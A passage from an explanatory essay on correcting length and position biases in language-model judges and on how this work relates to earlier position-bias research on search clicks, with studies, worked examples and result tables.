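In the test with answers about the Moon, the assumption was true by design. The correction raised the share of error-free answers in the top five by 20 to 32 percentage points for the five competent judges with the strongest preference for elaboration. Only two of those judges had enough sets of answers for a meaningful significance test, and both gains were significant. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which preferred terse answers, the correction lowered the share from 93% to 87%. Fitting a trend to the scores and subtracting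 it afterwards worked as well as building the bias into the model, as expected, since both methods rely on the same assumption.

Xu and colleagues then simulated a judge and varied the correlation between quality and elaboration. The correction helped less as the correlation rose, and became harmful above about 0.45. With other settings, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

Real data show both outcomes:

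| Data | Measure | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Best summaries identified | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Best two answers identified | 58% | 52% |

The researchers used human labels to fit the correction that produced the large gain on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, where the worse answer looks attractive. The gain shows that length had misled the judge, but not that anyone could have detected this from the judge's verdicts alone.

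### Two versions of the same answer

The bias becomes identifiable if the judge sees the same content in both styles. Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in a terse and an elaborated version and gave the two versions a single quality score. When the judge compares them, quality cancels:

log-odds that the elaborated version wins = c + order-effect term

If the elaborated version wins 69% of the time after correcting for order, c is 0.8. The elaborated answer with an apparent score of 1.4 has a quality of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, so the terse answer, at 1.0, is better.

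With eight pairs of versions, moving c by up to 1 from its best estimate lowered the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the recorded verdicts) by as much as 10.8, which makes the verdicts about 49,000 times less probable. With 40 pairs, the log-likelihood fell by as much as 172.7. More data therefore helps to estimate c when the shared quality scores are included, whereas it added nothing without them.

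The method depends on the two versions being equally good, which is much harder to ensure for a legal explanation or an essay than for short factual statements. It also assumes that elaboration adds the same amount to every answer's score. If elaboration raises the scores of weak answers more than those of strong ones, a single value of c will correct some answers too much and others too little.

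### Checking against trusted labels

When paired versions aren't practical, a developer can collect a few comparisons from people or a more reliable judge. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

They tested this 6,000 times for each number of labels. With five labels, the check wrongly approved a harmful correction twice. With ten or more it never did, but the sample was small, so the true rate could be as high as 6% of sets. The check approved useful corrections only 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, 76% of the best answers made the top five, compared with 85% when the correction was always on.

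Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on one set, though the developer can reuse the decision about whether to apply a correction on similar sets. The labels also have to be free of the bias being corrected. If the strong judge overrates elaboration too, its labels may lead the developer to reject a correction that would have helped.

### Why order is different

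Swapping two answers changes their order but not their content, so comparisons can identify the order effect, b, even when they can't identify the effect of length. The exact condition, which Cai and colleagues give in their work on DIAL, is that the comparisons link all the answers together and at least one loop of comparisons has order effects that don't cancel.

Take the loop A against B, B against C, and C against A, and add up the log-odds that the first-named answer wins each time. The score gaps cancel:

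(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Around a loop of comparisons, the quality differences cancel and only the order effects remain. Each comparison contributes +b if the judge saw the first-named answer first, and −b if it saw that answer second. If the judge saw A before B, B before C, and C before A, the total is 3b, so we can calculate b even though no pair appeared in both orders. A pair shown in both orders makes the shortest loop, A against B and then B against A, with a total of 2b.

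The same condition can be stated using a matrix with one row per comparison. Each row has +1 in one answer's column, −1 in the other's, and either +1 or −1 in a last column for the order. For N answers, the matrix must have rank N, meaning that N of its columns are independent. That is enough to determine N − 1 score gaps and one order effect.

The condition fails if a developer compares a new model only with old ones and always shows the new model's answer first. Every loop of comparisons then alternates between new and old answers, so the order effects cancel. Because the new model's answers always come first, the data can't separate the effect of coming first from the quality of those answers, just as they can't separate the effect of length from quality. The documents that never changed rank had the same problem. In each case, the remedy is to show the same content in more than one way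 or to add labels that don't have the bias.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with pairs shown in both orders, which easily meets the condition. In theory a single suitable loop of comparisons would be enough, but only if the judge has the same position bias b for every pair. Some judges, such as GPT-4-Turbo, seem to favor the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so it's safer to show every pair in both orders.

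The judges' scores may still favour long answers, so DIAL adds a limited number of human comparisons. It combines the judges' shared ranking and their main disagreements in the way that best matches the human votes, instead of estimating a separate human score for every answer. For 30 answers, this might mean estimating three numbers instead of 29. If human preferences fit such a combination, the expected error from limited data falls in the same proportion, to about a tenth.

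If every judge overrates length by the same amount, no combination of their scores will remove the bias, and only human votes can correct it. DIAL sets how much it relies on the judges by testing how well each option predicts human votes left out of the fitting.

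## Was the work on judges a rediscovery, and what passes between the fields now?

Search researchers published the exact condition for separating relevance from position bias in 2023, and researchers working on language-model judges published similar results for verdicts in 2026. The later work looks like a rediscovery, though both groups may have learned the idea from older statistics, or one may have borrowed it from the other.

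The papers' citations are some evidence of whether the work on judges was a rediscovery, but they aren't proof, because researchers often know about work they don't cite.

### What the papers on judges cite

Some early papers on language-model judges drew on psychology. Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from research on social cognition, the study of how people think about themselves and others. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained language models as judges, compares their position bias with that of human decision-makers and cites studies from 1984 and 2006. It also cites a 2018 paper on position bias by Wang and co-authors. This may be the Google study of email search, which was also published in 2018 and has a first author named Wang. If so, at least one early paper on judges cited the search work. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, also notes that position bias is common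 in human decisions and across machine learning.

Four later papers drew on quite different sources:

| Paper | Research on search clicks | Other work it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | None discussed | Mostly recent studies of language models |
| Xu and colleagues | None cited | Psychometrics and econometrics |
| Cai and colleagues | None cited | Statistics of paired comparisons, models of unreliable raters |
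| Qiao and colleagues | Inverse propensity scoring, dual learning, the Baidu tests | Language models for sorting search results |

Cai and colleagues came close to the search literature when they cited a 2013 paper from the Web Search and Data Mining conference, which had published Craswell and Taylor's click-model study five years earlier. But the 2013 paper is about combining comparisons from crowd workers, not about clicks.

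### Older statistics

The order-effect term in Cai and colleagues' model is not a rediscovery of search research. They trace it to 1977 work by Davidson and Beaver, which predates web search, and to a 2004 paper by Thomas Augustin in a journal of mathematical psychology. Search researchers also tried a similar term for rank, with poor results.

The identifiability result also resembles older results, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They write that their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician, someone who studies how to measure abilities and attitudes. Econometrics has a similar result. Researchers who follow the same workers for several years often give each worker a separate constant, which absorbs everything about that worker that stays the same. They then can't estimate the effect of country of birth, because it never changes, but they can estimate the effect of joining a union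 by comparing workers before and after they join.

A single answer has a fixed length, just as a worker has a fixed country of birth, but writing the answer in two versions lets its length vary, as union membership does when a worker joins a union. Xu and colleagues cite Gary Chamberlain's 1980 paper on data with repeated observations of the same subject and Erling Andersen's 1970 paper on a related method for test scores.

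Exam marking raises the same problem. A low mark may mean a weak student or a strict examiner, and if every examiner marks a separate group of students, there is no way to tell which from the marks. Some students need marks from more than one examiner, much as some documents need to appear at more than one rank. Xu and colleagues cite John Linacre's 1989 thesis on models that separate the examiner's effect from the student's ability.

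The identifiability result may well be a rediscovery of work on search, since Xu and colleagues cite none of the click research. They acknowledge that it applies a known result from statistics. They present as new the demonstration that this result applies to language-model judges, whose biases other researchers had been "correcting" as if the comparisons could measure them.

It is harder to tell whether the swap test was rediscovered or borrowed. It resembles FairPairs, which swapped neighbouring search results in 2006, but varying the order of items is such a basic precaution in experiments that the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

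### Methods borrowed on purpose

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that DebiasFirst borrows from search, and they credit Ai and colleagues' dual-learning paper for the idea of estimating propensities by shuffling. The connection was natural because their language model sorts search results and several of them work on search. But DebiasFirst uses "propensity" in a different sense, so the original proof doesn't apply to it.

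Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, connects search to generative models through the contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a system is given a context, takes one action and receives a reward. In search, the context is the query, the action is the ranking shown and the reward is the clicks. In language-model training, the context is the prompt, the action is the answer and the reward is a score from a reward model.

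The ranking part of the thesis deals directly with bias. Gupta developed a method that limits the risk of a correction making the ranking worse, without relying on assumptions about user behavior. The part on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, aims to make training more efficient and less erratic, but it doesn't correct biases in the reward.

### Using a judge to estimate examination

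Language models are also used to correct for position bias in clicks. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, used one to estimate propensities at Viator, a travel site that shows its search results in a grid. Most earlier estimates assumed that people read down a single list. Swapping results in a live experiment would have measured attention across the grid, but Viator could run few such experiments and had to plan them months ahead.

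Instead, they had GPT-4o-mini score how well each result matched the query, from 0 to 100, for 8,439 logged searches. They then compared click rates for results that had the same score but appeared in different cells:

propensity of a cell = click rate in that cell / click rate in the top-left cell

For each score, Petrov and colleagues divided a cell's click rate by the top-left cell's, then averaged these ratios to get the cell's propensity. Suppose results with a score of 85 get clicks on 10% of views in the top-left cell and on 4% in another cell. The ratio for that score is 0.4. If the average across scores is also 0.4, a click in the second cell counts 2.5 times as much as one in the top-left cell. The calculation assumes that users always examine the top-left result, which the researchers justify partly with the Cornell eye-tracking study.

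The estimates showed patterns that a single list can't represent. Attention fell more sharply from the first column to the second than from the third to the fourth. In the second row, it rose by about 10% from the third column to the fourth, perhaps because the last result stands out at the edge of the screen. In the third row, which people usually have to scroll to see, the difference between left and right almost disappeared.

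The method depends on results with the same score being equally relevant in every cell. This would fail if Viator's ranking system used information that GPT-4o-mini didn't have, such as which tours people tend to book. If the results in the example's second cell were only four-fifths as relevant as those in the top-left cell, the true propensity would be 0.5, and a click should count twice, not 2.5 times.

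Petrov and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating propensities separately for results with excellent, good and fair scores. The three curves were almost identical, which is reassuring. But if the ranking system's extra information mattered equally in all three groups, the curves would still match, and all would be too steep.

A ranking system trained with these propensities matched Viator's existing one on NDCG@10 and beat it by about 2% on a weighted version. The weighted version gives more weight to searches where the existing system had put the booked item low on the page. This is meant to reduce position bias, but it also favours any competitor by concentrating on the existing system's worst cases. BM25, the keyword formula, trailed the existing system by 42% on the ordinary measure but only 11% on the weighted one. The 2% gain is therefore weak evidence that the new system is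 better, and Petrov and colleagues planned a live test.

### Labels instead of clicks

A search company could also train on a language model's relevance labels instead of clicks. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* tested this with logs from two Chinese search engines, Sogou and Baidu, using about 260,000 training queries from each. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, read the results for each query as a list and graded every page from 0 to 4. Labelling about 2.6 million query-page pairs took 7.6 hours on eight graphics cards, which costs about $50 at the paper's rental price.

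The researchers trained the same kind of ranking model on these labels and, separately, on clicks. For the clicks they used gradient reversal, which aims to keep relevance out of the estimate of position bias and was the most effective correction they tried. The table shows NDCG@10 against human ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Queries | Sogou, clicks | Sogou, model labels | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, model labels |
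|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.606 | 0.631 |
| Frequent | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The labels did better overall, but clicks did slightly better on frequent queries. Their lead was much larger on Sogou when only the first result was counted, at 0.923 against 0.833. Many pages match the words of a popular query, so the best choice depends more on things like a site's authority, which clicks partly reflect. Giving Qwen numerical measures of authority didn't help.

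On Sogou, the correction for clicks accounted for very little of the score. Training on raw clicks already gave 0.867.

Clicks also provide few examples of bad pages, because a search engine rarely shows them. When the researchers added ten pages they had judged irrelevant by hand to the Sogou test, the click-trained model's performance fell much more than the label-trained model's. This supports one of the explanations for the poor results in the Baidu tests.

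However, the comparison somewhat favours the labels, because Qwen followed the same grading criteria as the human raters, while users clicked on whatever they wanted, as with the query "adobe".

Training on both sources worked best overall, scoring 0.890 on Sogou and 0.633 on Baidu. The combined system could learn to weight the labels differently for different queries, but the weight barely changed, from about 0.97 for frequent queries to 0.99 for the rest.

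### How a judge's bias could reach the search results

Where users look doesn't affect Qwen's labels, but the order of the list Qwen is given may. The researchers gave it each list in the order the search engine had originally shown because they expected a good order to produce better labels, though they acknowledge the risk of position bias.

Suppose two pages both deserve a grade of 2, and the old engine ranked one first and the other eighth. If Qwen gives the first page an extra point a quarter of the time, their average grades will be 2.25 and 2. The new ranking system will learn to favour whatever distinguishes the first page, probably including features that the old engine already favoured. That page then stays near the top and starts the next round of labelling in first place again. This is the "currency conversion" loop with a language model in place of the users. Inverse propensity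 scoring based on human attention wouldn't correct it, because the bias comes from the model.

The bias could even make the labels look better, because the old rankings were fairly good and a model that favours the top of the list will tend to agree with human raters. On Sogou, grades from whole lists scored 0.866 against the human ratings, compared with 0.848 for grades that Qwen gave one page at a time. Some of that gain may come from comparing pages with one another, and some from copying the old order.

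Shuffling the lists would separate the two. If the advantage disappeared, the original order had caused it. Three passes in different orders would take only about 23 hours, less than half the 52 hours Qwen needed to grade the pages one at a time.

Grading pages separately removes this order effect but not a preference for appearance. A judge that favors elaborate text may give padded pages high grades, which would give publishers a reason to pad their pages. Marwah Alaofi and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models "can be fooled" into labelling a document as relevant. People can manipulate clicks too, but users who open a padded page and quickly go back leave a record that it disappointed them. A search engine trained only on a model's labels wouldn't learn from that record.

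The same preference could also distort Viator's propensities, even though GPT-4o-mini scored each result separately. If the model overrated long descriptions, it could give a mediocre tour with a long description the same score as a better tour with a short one. Viator's ranking system would tend to put the better tour higher, where it would get more clicks because of its quality. The method would attribute those clicks to position and so give too much weight to clicks lower on the page.
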